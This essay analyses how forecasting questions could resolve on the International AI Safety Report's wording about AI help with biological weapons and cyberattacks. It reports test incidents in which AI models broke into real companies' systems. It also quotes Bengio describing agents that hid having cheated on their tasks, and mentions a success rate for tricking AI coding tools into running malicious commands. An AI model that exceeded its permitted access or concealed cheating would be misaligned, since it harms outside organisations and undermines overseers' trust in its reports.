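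### Why the balance stayed uncertain

A program that finds vulnerabilities helps both people who want to exploit them and people who want to repair them. The first edition said AI would be likely to favour attackers if it automated tasks needed for an attack but not the corresponding defences, or if attackers got access to the best AI while some defenders did not. It gave hospitals as an example of such defenders, because they have small security budgets and complicated old networks. Defenders may also be slow to install a repair, since they must first check that it doesn't disrupt anything.

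Bengio added an argument for each side in October 2025. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and repair them all. But an attacker usually has to complete several steps, and the defender could notice any of them. If an attack takes five steps and the defender has a 20% chance of detecting each one, the attacker gets through unnoticed about 33% of the time. If AI helps the attacker halve the chance of detection at each step, the attacker's success rate rises to 59%. If AI instead helps the defender raise that chance to 30%, the success rate falls to 17%. Modest changes in detection at each step make a large difference to the outcome, and nobody has measured whether AI is raising or lowering the chance of detection.

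The First Key Update also cites a prediction from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will almost certainly make cyber offence more effective and efficient by 2027. The centre expects AI to offer opportunities for defence too, so its prediction doesn't settle whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The second edition adds that defenders in critical sectors hesitate to adopt AI tools because there is no standard method for checking their quality, while attackers face no such constraint. It still concludes that it is uncertain which side will benefit more. This balance is a poor subject for a forecasting question because none of the three documents specifies what evidence would change that conclusion, and the wording could stay the same even if AI changed cybersecurity a great deal.

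### How the February wording has held up

Two months after the second edition, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of what it called a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that the model was a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was at finding them in practice.

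This makes the edition's wording on capability out of date. The wording emphasises finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code, but the new model improved most clearly at exploiting flaws, which is a later stage of an attack. The model was seven months ahead of the earlier trend in April, so that trend would have reached the same level by about November. The February description would therefore probably be out of date by December 2026 even if Anthropic had never built the model.

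Mythos is weaker evidence about the balance between attackers and defenders. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their own software, which is the opposite of the unequal access the first edition warned about. How much this helps depends on whether those organisations can fix their software before attackers obtain a similar model.

Incidents disclosed in 2026 tested the wording on autonomy more directly. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests,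 as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

These incidents are evidence that models can get into real systems without a person choosing the target or approving each step. By September 2026, it was therefore no longer safe to infer from the February edition that AI could not do this. We can learn little from them about how much AI helps human attackers, because the testers were not trying to break into anyone's systems, so there was no attacker whose success we could compare with and without AI. The incidents do make future uplift more plausible, since an attacker with access to a similar model might direct it at a target, though the safeguards on public models could make that harder.

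The definition of an attack determines whether the incidents contradict the statement that AI "cannot yet" execute cyberattacks autonomously. The second edition describes an attack as ending when the attackers achieve their objectives, such as stealing data or destroying systems. By that definition, a break-in during a badly configured test might not count, even if the model did all the technical work. The same incidents would strongly support a Yes if the question asked only whether an AI system had entered a real organisation's computers without human direction.

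## Who decides the wording, and how has the drafting shaped it?

Bengio and about 30 writers decide the wording of the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominate experts to comment on drafts, but no government has to approve a sentence before publication, so forecasters can't treat an edition as the agreed position of 30 governments. Well over a hundred people and organisations comment on the drafts, so an edition also reflects more than Bengio's personal opinion.

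### From first draft to published text

The second edition names 33 writers besides the Chair: two lead writers, three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. In its introduction, Bengio and colleagues describe a "writing team" of over 100 experts, but that number includes the government nominees, who only review the text. Their account of the process puts the team at just over 30, which better reflects who drafted the report.

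The writers first send early drafts to outside specialists. A consolidated draft then goes to three groups at once: the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel, leading researchers who serve as Senior Advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The companies that reviewed the second edition included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. About 30 civil society organisations also reviewed it, including RAND and the Alan Turing Institute. The writers and the Chair then consider the comments and incorporate them "where appropriate".

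Under procedures that the UK government published in February 2024, a secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. Nine of the 14 secretariat members named in the second edition work for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The other five work at Mila, the Quebec institute where Bengio is based. UK officials therefore follow the drafting closely and probably influence the presentation, but they have no right to overrule the Chair.

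When panel members disagree, the 2024 procedures require the Chair and the secretariat to seek a consensus first, and the Chair decides if they fail. Panel members then see a near-final version, and any who still disagree can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. Neither edition's table of contents lists an appendix of dissenting views, and the biological and cyber sections of the second edition contain no dissenting footnote. This is only weak evidence that everyone agreed, since a panel member may accept a sentence they dislike.

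These rules formally applied to the first report, and the government planned to review them before any later one. Its web page about the panel advising Bengio lists only one update since then, a new list of members in July 2025, and still describes the option to record dissent. That option probably existed for the second edition too, although Bengio and colleagues don't mention it in their account of the process.

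The procedures call for an open and publicly known process, but they do not require anyone to publish drafts or review comments. The editions list their reviewers but not what each one asked for. An outsider can therefore learn that OpenAI commented on the second edition, but not whether its comments changed the text.

### In what sense is it a consensus text?

In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that the writing team had full discretion over the content. The Chair's publicity makes the panel's role sound larger. A press release distributed by the news agency AAP describes the report as "backed by" the panel. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, an opinion article by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl that accompanied the First Key Update, refers to the "backing of 30 countries". The UK government's list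 of the experts advising Bengio says they will also "share and promote the findings" at home. These descriptions are compatible because a government can support publishing a scientific review without agreeing with every sentence in it.

The contributors claim only limited agreement. In the first edition, Bengio and the other experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". The second edition reports "a high degree of convergence" on core findings and lists three: AI capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and risk management is improving but insufficient. None of these concerns how much AI helps a novice make a weapon, or whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Bengio and colleagues add that contributors differ on how severe the risks may become. A resolver therefore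 has no basis for assuming that all the experts endorsed a particular sentence about biological or cyber uplift.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) involves governments much more directly. Their delegates approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, in meetings with the scientists who drafted them. The IPCC also releases drafts and review comments after it finishes a report, so readers can often trace how a sentence changed. The UK government said in 2024 that best practice at the IPCC and similar bodies had inspired the principles for the AI report, but it did not adopt the practice of having governments approve the text.

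This difference affects how much a sentence counts as evidence. Governments find an IPCC summary harder to disown once they have approved it, but they may weaken the wording before they do. No government can block a sentence in the AI report, so Bengio can be blunter, but a government that dislikes the result can more easily say it never agreed to it.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise between these two approaches. An advisory council for the UN panel could amend a report's language if two-thirds of the council's members approved, and dissenting opinions could be recorded in notes. If the votes were published, forecasters could see whether a sentence had passed easily or barely.

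### What changed between the editions

Any attempt to explain the new wording in the second edition has to deal with several changes that happened at about the same time.

| | First edition, January 2025 | Second edition, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership of the writing | Daniel Privitera as lead writer, Sören Mindermann as scientific lead | Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl as lead writers |
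| Countries on the panel | 30, including the United States | 29, without the United States |
| OpenAI among the listed reviewers | No | Yes |
| Scope | Also covers bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects | "Emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities |
| Standard parts of a section | Evidence gaps and challenges for policymakers | The same, with updates since the last edition |

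The lead writers changed between editions, but 13 of the 28 members of the first edition's writing group also wrote for the second. Privitera and Mindermann advised the Chair on planning until July 2025, then consulted for the team. Vasilios Mavroudis, who co-wrote the benchmark behind the first edition's 79% figure for o1, was a writer on both editions. The lists of contributors do not show who drafted which section, so outsiders can't tell whether new people wrote the biological or cyber passages in the second edition.

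The US nominee on the panel for the first edition was Saif M. Khan of the Department of Commerce. In July 2025, the UK government's list named Abby Warren, a lawyer at the same department. The second edition lists no American nominee. When it came out, Bengio confirmed that the United States had given feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one.

The reason the United States declined to sign is not public, and the Department of Commerce did not answer a journalist's question about it. The administration may have disliked the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments more broadly, since it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization in January 2026. The published procedures do not mention signatures, so declining to sign probably meant refusing to appear among the nominating countries. Some American comments may still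 have influenced the text.

The United States' withdrawal is unlikely to be the reason the writers added "technical feedback only". *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) used the same phrase in November 2025, when the panel still had representatives of 30 countries.

The second edition's phrase "over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct but easy to misread. It covers 32 nominees, from 29 countries plus the EU, the OECD and the UN. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a page on the Chair's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), also gives the number of nations as 29. A forecasting question requiring the next edition to have "the backing of at least 30 countries" could resolve No on that condition alone.

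### What the asterisks reveal about company sources

In the second edition, an asterisk marks any source published by a for-profit AI company, or with more than half of its authors working at such a company. A paper with four company employees among its eight authors does not meet the second condition.

Industry funding doesn't count towards an asterisk, so a source without one is not necessarily independent of the industry. The virology test on which o3 beat 94% of experts has no asterisk, although industry supported its development. Neither does the source for the novice trial that the industry's Frontier Model Forum helped to fund.

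Even so, judging by the asterisks in the biological and cyber sections, much of the evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous comes from companies, while most of the reasons for doubt come from elsewhere. All five sources for the statement that developers released models with extra safeguards have an asterisk, as do all five for the statement that developers increasingly report attackers using their models. The asterisk is missing from all three sources for the view that practical barriers still hold novices back, and from three of the four sources on why AI systems fail at long attacks.

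This is partly unavoidable, since both of those statements describe what companies did or reported, and developers have the easiest access to models without safeguards. But a company may gain from a reputation for powerful models, or from appearing responsible, and outsiders can rarely check its account. The best support for a Yes is the sentence about "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", which cites three sources, two of them with asterisks. Comparing the share of company sources across editions requires first confirming that both use the same definition.

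### Did drafting by many hands shape the wording?

The second edition attributes claims to "some experts", follows each capability with a barrier, ends on uncertainty and borrows careful phrases from companies. We might expect these features in a text with this many reviewers, but a single careful author might also produce them if the evidence were mixed or the format required it.

The biological section attributes opposing views to unnamed experts. Some stress the practical barriers that novices still face, while others argue that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. The section cites outside publications for each view, so the disagreement exists outside the drafting process, although the passage looks like a compromise between reviewers. Under the 2024 principles, writers must acknowledge disagreement among experts, so even a single author would have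 to report it. The section's doubts may also rest on fewer sources than the plural "experts" suggests, since Bengio and colleagues cite one of these publications again for the weaknesses of earlier uplift studies and for the unclear effect of chat interfaces on risk.

The report pairs capabilities with barriers less often than one might expect. In the Key information box on biological and chemical risks, only one of the five bullets clearly does so, adding to the virology result that there are material barriers to making weapons. The cyber box has two such bullets, including the statement that AI is automating more parts of cyberattacks but cannot yet carry them out autonomously.

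The first edition made similar pairings under different lead writers and with a wider scope, so the later changes in writers and scope cannot explain the habit. The facts can explain much of it, since an accurate summary would have to mention both test scores and laboratory results. As the Cambridge trial later confirmed, a model can do very well on a written test without making novices much more successful in a laboratory.

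Closing statements of uncertainty are more regular. All four paragraphs on malicious uses of AI in the executive summary end with a limitation. The one on cyberattacks ends with uncertainty about whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, and the one on weapons ends with the difficulty of assessing material barriers. The format is a plausible cause, because every section of the second edition has to identify evidence gaps. Uncertainty will therefore feature prominently even if the evidence improves. Bengio and colleagues also say that they concentrate on issues that remain particularly uncertain. This narrower focus may have made the edition as a whole more tentative, but it explains less about the wording on biological and cyber risks, which both editions cover.

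A forecaster should learn very little from a sentence that the report's format makes almost certain to appear. Suppose she gives a 30% chance that AI substantially helps novices make weapons. She thinks the next edition's summary has a 95% chance of ending with a statement of uncertainty if AI does help, and a 98% chance if it doesn't. If the summary ends that way, her probability should fall only from 30% to 29%. If it doesn't, her probability should rise to about 52%.

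The company wording is the easiest to trace. "Could not rule out" closely follows what developers wrote about their own models in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues cite those documents. The phrase became prominent because the developers' statements were themselves the new evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all reviewed the second edition, so they had an opportunity to protect their own wording, though they may not have needed to. The first edition relied heavily on OpenAI's tests of o1 and reported the company's own risk rating, even though OpenAI was not a listed reviewer. It is not possible to tell from the public record whether a company's comments, the new lead writers or the source documents determined the final phrase.

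### Better evidence of editing

Differences within a single edition are more revealing, because the evidence, leadership and scope are the same throughout. The second edition reports in at least six places that developers could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. The word "meaningful" qualifies the possible help in the list of key developments and the Key information box, but not in the executive summary, the introduction, the opening of the biological section or the conclusion.

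This small difference matters to a resolver because almost no test could exclude the possibility that a model gives a novice any help at all, so the version without "meaningfully" is close to trivial. The variation suggests that different people wrote or shortened the passages without agreeing on a standard form, though one person could also have varied the wording to avoid repetition.

The cyber section's mistaken sentence about the 77% result is a similar case. The Key information box merges two competitions that the main text keeps separate. An error in condensing the text would explain this well, but one writer could have made it as easily as a committee. Several rounds of review failed to catch it, although it was in one of the most widely read parts of the section.

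The First Key Update can also be compared with an opinion article published the same day in October 2025 and signed only by the Chair and the two lead writers. In the article, Bengio and colleagues write that advanced models "could now assist in developing biological weapons", where the Key Update has "could soon". Reviewers may have asked for the weaker word, but newspaper-style articles also tend to drop qualifications, and the Key Update states elsewhere that AI capabilities "are uplifting" biological threats. On cyberattacks, both texts say that the balance between attackers and defenders is unclear, which suggests that the writers were themselves uncertain and were not just conceding to the panel.

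Successive drafts and the comments on them could answer most of these questions. Without them, it is reasonable to attribute the main changes in substance to new evidence, such as the developers' precautionary releases and the reports of attackers using AI. The regular statements of uncertainty are partly due to the format. It is unknown how much the reviewers softened or strengthened any particular sentence.

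### Is the text too cautious or too alarmed?

Some of the dispute about tone is about the Chair, Bengio. He and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI, have warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, while their fellow pioneer Yann LeCun has dismissed such concerns as nonsense. Hinton is a Senior Adviser to the report and LeCun is not, but the full list of contributors weakens any suspicion that the text leans towards alarm. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who often criticises exaggerated claims about AI, was a Senior Adviser to both editions, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor was a writer on both.

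A critic of alarmism has a better argument about the emphasis of the biological passages. The executive summary says that developers could not rule out their models helping novices, but it omits that earlier uplift studies had found little or no effect. Bengio and colleagues were fairer in their October article, where they wrote that the companies could not definitively prove that their models posed risks, but could not rule it out either. Their general defence for drawing attention to unproven dangers is what the second edition calls the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act too early may adopt useless measures, while those who wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

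On cyberattacks, the stronger complaint is that the text was too cautious, or at least soon became so. The February 2026 statement said that AI "cannot yet" execute attacks autonomously. Within months, developers disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during tests, which put the statement in doubt. The writers use Key Updates to address such delays, but they appear to have issued none since then, so the doubtful statement is still their latest on autonomous attacks.

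## Which part of an edition speaks for it, and does the Chair?

Neither edition of the International AI Safety Report has an official one-sentence conclusion about biological weapons or cyberattacks. The second edition describes AI help with biological weapons in several passages, with different wording and emphasis, and its account of its scope and process does not rank those passages. Bengio, the Chair, has ultimate responsibility for the text, but neither edition includes a separate Chair's summary, and much of what he says in public is his own opinion. A resolver can therefore reach different answers about the same edition, depending on which passage they use and whether they count the Chair's statements.

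### The parts of an edition

The second edition opens with three forewords, a list of key developments since January 2025 and an executive summary of about three pages. Each section on a risk begins with a Key information box, followed by the main text. Near the end of the section, a short "Updates" paragraph describes what has changed since the previous edition. The extended summary for policymakers does not appear in the edition's table of contents, so a forecast question that names only "the report" may or may not cover it.

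The first edition lists "key findings", while the second lists "key developments". Unlike findings, developments have to be new, so if AI had helped novices equally in both years, there would have been no reason to include that help in the second list.

Only the forewords, and the Chair's note in the first edition, come from named individuals. The second edition has three forewords, by Bengio, Kanishka Narayan (the UK's AI minister) and Ashwini Vaishnaw (an Indian minister). None of the forewords states how much AI helps anyone make a weapon or carry out an attack. Vaishnaw writes that the edition reviews concentration of power, which has no section of its own, so his foreword isn't a reliable guide to the contents.

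The writing team is jointly responsible for the summaries, boxes and main text, and the Chair has overall responsibility. A sentence in the executive summary therefore has no more formal authority than one in an "Updates" paragraph. In practice, the main text and the "Updates" paragraphs have the advantage of citing sources. The executive summary and the Key information boxes don't, so a resolver who doubts a sentence there has to find the matching passage in the main text. In the cyber section, that check would have shown that two competitions are confused in the box.

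A resolver might also want to ask someone what a sentence means. In the first edition, Bengio directed questions about the content to the Scientific Lead, Sören Mindermann, and the secretariat. The second edition gives only the secretariat's address, and neither edition lists the Chair as a contact for questions.

The press release is not part of the edition. PR Newswire distributed it on the day of publication, and AAP lists the release's source as the Office of the Chair. AAP's copy carries a notice that this version has an extra quotation at the end, so two resolvers could read different versions of the release.

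News coverage can change the meaning further. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview with the Chair about the second edition, says the edition emphasises that scientific advances have "heightened the threat of new biological weapons". In the list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues say only that those advances "have heightened concerns about misuse". Concerns can grow without the threat growing, so the paraphrase makes a stronger claim than the text.

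### Three answers about biological weapons

Suppose the question is whether the second edition finds that AI gives novices meaningful help in making biological weapons, and the resolver may read only one part of the edition.

| Part of the second edition | Main wording | Likely answer from this part alone |
|---|---|---|
| Key developments | "heightened concerns about misuse" | No |
| Executive summary | "difficult to assess" how far material barriers still hold people back | No |
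| Key information box | "substantial uncertainty remains" about the effect on risk | No |
| Opening of the main text | AI can "lower existing expertise barriers, allowing more actors to cause harm" | Unclear, because it gives no size for the effect |
| Main text on uplift | Evidence of real-world uplift is "mixed" | Probably No |
| "Updates" paragraph | "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone" | Arguably Yes |

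The executive summary, the Key information box and the "Updates" paragraph are consistent because they cover different things. The "Updates" paragraph describes how much AI helps with certain tasks. The executive summary describes obstacles that this help might not remove, such as obtaining equipment and materials. The box describes the overall effect on risk, which depends on both.

An invented example shows how all three can be right. Suppose a novice has to succeed at two stages, acquiring what the project needs and then doing the laboratory work. AI doubles the chance of succeeding at the first stage from 10% to 20% and makes no difference to the second. If the novice has a 1% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, AI raises the overall chance from 0.1% to 0.2%. If the laboratory chance is 20%, AI raises the overall chance from 2% to 4%. AI gives the same help in both cases, but the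 increase in danger is 20 times as large in the second. Someone who knew exactly how much AI helped with acquisition could still be very uncertain about the risk.

The summaries also differ, to a lesser degree, in how they treat material barriers. The Key information box presents these barriers as a fact and lists them as one reason the effect on risk is uncertain. The executive summary says it is hard to tell how much they still constrain people. Someone who read only the box would probably be slightly more reassured.

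The differences in emphasis between the parts are harder to reconcile. The sentence about "substantially more" assistance does not appear in the list of key developments, the executive summary or the Key information box. The box has a bullet on what changed since January 2025, but that bullet covers AI "co-scientists" (systems that support researchers), not uplift. Perhaps the writers left the sentence out of the summaries because it still needed confirmation from larger studies. A policymaker who read only the summaries would not learn that the edition contains it.

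The sentence is also broader than the evidence in the main text. It refers to "controlled studies", but the main text includes only one trial in which people with AI had a clear advantage. The tasks in that trial, run by Anthropic, were proxies for acquiring a weapon, not for weapons development in general. One of the sentence's three sources is the virology test, which did not measure uplift.

The word "mixed" also describes the earlier uplift studies, which the "Updates" paragraph omits because it covers only what is new. The two passages therefore summarise different sets of evidence, and neither is wrong about the evidence it covers.

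The edition as a whole supports a No if the question requires a finding, and a Yes if the question requires only a passage suggesting that AI helps more than the internet does. The second condition is much easier to meet. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the six parts in the table a 10% chance of containing a sentence that a resolver would read as Yes. If the parts were independent, the chance of at least one such sentence would be about 47%. They aren't independent, since the same team writes them all from the same evidence, so the chance is between 10% and 47%. If the question covers only the executive summary, the chance stays at 10%.

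### Comparing one edition with the next

The first edition also makes its strongest biological claim in the main text, where Bengio writes that the evidence "suggests that general-purpose AI amplifies weapons risks by helping novices" to create or access existing weapons. But the Key information box in the same section says AI's practical utility for novices "remains uncertain".

The direction of change between the editions depends on which parts we compare. The main text became more cautious. In 2025 it said that AI amplifies the risk by helping novices, and in 2026 it says that the evidence is mixed. The Key information box became more alarming, going from saying that AI was lowering some barriers to saying that developers could not rule out meaningful help to novices.

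The executive summary also became more alarming, mainly because it dropped a reassurance. In 2025 it stated that real attempts to develop such weapons "still require substantial additional resources and expertise". In 2026 it said that the strength of the material barriers was hard to assess. A forecaster who compared the 2025 main text with the 2026 executive summary could easily mistake a difference between parts for a change over the year.

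### Is there a Chair's summary?

In diplomacy, a chair's summary is an account of a meeting that the chair issues on their own authority, without asking the delegations to agree to it. Neither edition's table of contents lists one. The executive summary doesn't qualify, because it is part of the report and the report's writers produced it jointly. On the Chair's website, Bengio and colleagues introduce the second edition with an abstract that describes its purpose and contributors but gives no findings about weapons or cyberattacks.

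If a forecasting question named the "Chair's summary" as its source, the resolver would have to use another source. The executive summary would be the closest match in form, but the Chair is not its author. Bengio's articles and interviews are his own statements, but they aren't summaries of the report and have not been through its review.

The disclaimers are another reason to keep the two separate. The first edition states that it "does not represent the views of the Chair", any individual contributor, or any supporting government. The second says that it "does not necessarily represent" those views. Both add that the Chair has ultimate responsibility for the report and oversaw its development from beginning to end.

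The Chair can be responsible for the report without endorsing everything in it, just as an encyclopedia's editor can be responsible for its accuracy without agreeing with every article. But the 2025 wording went too far, since it would also cover Bengio's own foreword and the Chair's note, which do represent his views. "Not necessarily" avoids that problem, which may be why the writers added it.

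The new word makes a small difference for a forecaster. Under the 2025 disclaimer, readers could not infer Bengio's opinion from a sentence in the report, whereas now they may suspect that he agrees with it but cannot assume so. Neither disclaimer supports inferring that the report finds something because Bengio has said it.

### What the Chair's note changed

The Chair's note of January 2025 is the closest thing to a statement by the Chair within an edition. It is listed in the table of contents, and Bengio writes in the first person, admitting that "many experts, including myself" had thought a reasoning test was out of AI's reach until recently. Footnotes to three of the key findings refer readers to the note. A footnote to the "Key information" heading in the biological section does too, which means Bengio intended the note to qualify that section as well.

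In the note, Bengio tells readers to bear in mind that AI had "gained capabilities since the report was written". He does not revise any particular sentence of the report. None of the o3 results the note relies on came from a test of weapons knowledge or hacking. He argues by analogy that earlier advances in science and programming had produced more evidence of biological and cyber risks, so o3's advances might too. He adds that o3 could help protect people against misuse.

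By publication, o3 was one of the "near-future models" described in the biological section's warning, although OpenAI had not released it. Bengio wrote that there was "no information to confirm nor rule out major novel and/or immediate risks". The note therefore updates the section's description of what AI can do but not its conclusion about novices, so a question about that conclusion would have had the same answer without the note.

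Counting the note could change the result for a question about whether the report says that nobody can rule out a serious danger from an existing model. A resolver who counted it could answer Yes in January 2025, a year before the second edition reported similar statements from developers. But the developers had tested their models and could not exclude meaningful help to novices, whereas Bengio was saying that there was no public information either way.

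The note was still useful for predicting the next edition. Bengio expected progress in science to matter for biological risk, and he was proved right when o3 beat most experts on the virology test. The second edition has no equivalent note.

### Bengio as co-chair of the UN panel

Bengio also co-chairs, with the journalist Maria Ressa, the panel that produced the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published on 1 July 2026. At least five of the panel's 40 members, including Bengio, had worked on one or both editions of the International AI Safety Report. The UN report cites the second edition several times. Agreement between the two reports is therefore not fully independent confirmation.

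The panel lists biological weapons among the areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. It writes that "studies show that AI is progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying engineered biological agents, but immediately adds that the actual extent of the risk remains poorly understood. "Show" is stronger than the second edition's "suggest", and the change is hard to justify because the panel cites no study for the claim. The Cambridge trial, which had been public for more than four months by then, had found no significant benefit to novices on its main measure.

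The panel's executive summary is more tentative, saying that advanced AI "may allow novice private actors" to cause harm in several fields, including biotechnology and cybersecurity. A resolver who used the UN report would therefore again have to choose between parts. They would also have to remember its narrower mandate, which excludes military uses of AI and therefore any biological or chemical risks in the military domain.

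The cyber wording is more specific because the panel could draw on the models of spring 2026. The panel reports that advanced models "autonomously discovered many previously unknown software vulnerabilities", including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI can reproduce known flaws in real software, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year. These results are good evidence that capability has improved, but finding or reproducing a flaw is only part of an attack. The panel expects the balance between attackers and defenders to depend partly on whether defenders adopt AI.

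The panel's "1,000% surge" in Firefox security fixes needs correcting, because a rise from about 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026 is an increase of roughly 1,300% to 2,000%. These numbers also count repairs, so they show AI helping defenders and are weak evidence of how much it helps attackers. Another figure, a success rate of up to 84%, is for attackers tricking AI coding tools into running malicious commands. It doesn't measure uplift, because AI was the target.

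The UN report's disclaimer says that its content represents "a broad consensus among its members", although no member has to endorse every point. Bengio is a member, so we can infer that he broadly agrees with it. We can't infer this from the disclaimers in the International AI Safety Report. The UN report is therefore better evidence of Bengio's opinion, even though he is the sole chair of the International AI Safety Report.

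The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* is still not a personal statement. Its web page lists a message from Bengio and Ressa as a separate document. The United Nations also offers a transcript of the launch briefing, which both co-chairs joined, but warns that speech-recognition software produced it and that it is not an official record. A resolver should check any quotation from the transcript against the recording.

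According to a press release from the United Nations (2026), the panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027. The panel plans for its next annual report to inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York that May, so that report could come out before the next edition of the International AI Safety Report.

### Bengio as an individual

Bengio makes his strongest statements when speaking for himself. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, he said that uncontrolled AI agents had "autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks" and altered their answers to hide that they had cheated on their tasks. He called the dangers "real and imminent" and named catastrophic misuse, for example by terrorists, as one of three global threats. He did not mention biological weapons.

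Bengio's speech seems to conflict with the second edition, which said in February that AI could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. But he was describing events of "recent months", so he may have thought the February statement was correct when the team wrote it. The speech shows that he believed the facts had changed. It does not change what the edition says, and the published text of the speech mentions neither the International AI Safety Report nor the UN panel.

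The speech also does not identify the companies or incidents, although Bengio says that many independent experts have validated the behaviour. A resolver would have to match his description to particular cases before using it as evidence about what AI did. His description alone would be enough only if the question asked what Bengio had said.

In the speech, Bengio also told the Security Council that governments should license the most advanced AI, require liability insurance and make developers demonstrate to independent experts that a system is safe to train and deploy. The International AI Safety Report is not permitted to make policy recommendations, so on these points he cannot have been presenting its findings.

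## Should a question resolve on the first statement, the latest one or the Chair's?

A forecasting question about the International AI Safety Report can be about an event or a state. "Will the report say before 1 March 2026 that AI is increasing biological threats?" is about an event, so it resolves Yes as soon as a published edition says so, even if a later edition says otherwise. "Does the report hold, as of 1 March 2026, that AI is increasing biological threats?" is about a state, the report's position on that day, so an earlier statement counts only if nothing has replaced it.

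These two questions would probably have had different answers. The First Key Update of October 2025 stated that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats", so the event question resolves Yes. The second edition, published less than four months later, called the evidence of real-world uplift "mixed", so No is the better answer to the state question.

Some forecasting platforms make this distinction in how they word questions. According to Good Judgment Open's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, a question about whether something will happen "before" a date generally closes as soon as it happens, while a question about a situation "as of" a date generally stays open until then. The site also counts only events that occur after a question opens, unless otherwise stated. Under that rule, a question opened in March 2026 about whether the report will mention that developers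 could not rule out help to novices would need a new statement, because the February edition already contains one. Metaculus, another forecasting platform, once asked whether Facebook would add a feature explaining its news feed recommendations, and had to resolve the question as ambiguous because Facebook had already done so.

An event question also differs from the first-statement rule, under which the first relevant statement after the question opens decides the answer. If that statement doesn't support Yes, the question resolves No, whereas an event question would stay open and a later document could still resolve it Yes. Suppose a forecaster expects two relevant documents before the deadline and gives each a 20% chance of containing the required sentence. Her forecast should be 20% under either the first-statement or the latest-statement rule. For the event question, it should be 36%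 if the documents are independent and somewhat lower if they are likely to agree.

### What markets do when an official number changes

Bets on economic data raise the same problem every month. On 3 July 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that the country had gained 147,000 jobs in June (Calculated Risk, 2025, *June Employment Report*). The Bureau later cut the gain to 14,000 and then, on 5 September, revised it to a loss of 13,000 (Calculated Risk, 2025, *August Employment Report*). A question asking whether the United States gained jobs in June 2025 would therefore resolve Yes on the first statement and No on the 5 September revision.

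Kalshi's *PAYROLLS*, the US exchange's terms for bets on the jobs figure, excludes revisions published after a contract expires. Trading stops at 8:29 a.m., one minute before the Bureau releases the number, and the contract normally pays out within a day of expiring. Under these terms, a contract on whether the country gained jobs in June would have paid the Yes side in July, and the September revision would not have changed that. Kalshi's *YOYCPI*, which covers inflation, has the same clause, and its *POLITICALECONOMICEVENTS* extends the clause to announcements, which are more like statements in a report than economic figures are. Good Judgment Open also uses the first release by default.

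Practice on Polymarket, a prediction market that pays in digital currency, tends to be the opposite. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past decisions kept separately from the company's own documentation, reports a general preference for final data when a market's rules don't specify which data to use. Some earthquake markets stay open for 24 hours after a qualifying quake in case seismologists revise its magnitude. A proposed result that is valid on the data available may stand even if contradictory data arrive later, but if nobody has proposed one by then, voters have to consider the new data too. Two markets with identical rules could therefore resolve differently because someone proposed a result sooner in one of them.

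The AI report resembles jobs figures less than it seems to. A revised monthly jobs figure measures the same thing as the original and clearly replaces it. In November 2026, for example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised its estimate for September from 29,000 to 60,000. It attributes such revisions to additional reports from employers and to recalculated seasonal adjustments.

When the two editions of the International AI Safety Report differ, both statements may often be correct. The 2025 edition described what models could do for novices in late 2024, and the 2026 edition covered newer models, so a change in wording is not necessarily a correction. A new edition is more like the jobs figure for July than a revised figure for June. Some changes may also reflect editing rather than new evidence. The closest equivalent to a revised figure is an explicit correction, such as DARPA's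 reduction of its count of planted software flaws from 70 to 63.

Choosing between the first and the latest statement therefore partly determines which period and which AI models the question covers. The question should name the period, just as a bet on jobs figures names the month.

### For and against the first statement

Under the first-statement rule, a question resolves quickly and the resolution doesn't change. Forecasters learn how they did while they still remember their reasoning, and nobody has to monitor the series for years. The rule also limits the resolver's discretion, since a resolver can't pass over the first relevant document and wait for one they prefer.

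The main weakness of resolving on the first statement is that the view may soon be outdated. A question opened in March 2025 would have resolved on the First Key Update that October, less than four months before a full edition discussed the evidence at greater length. The result would arguably still be correct, because the question asked what the report would say next, but it would mislead readers if someone later quoted it as the report's current position. A date in the question's title would prevent most such misquotation.

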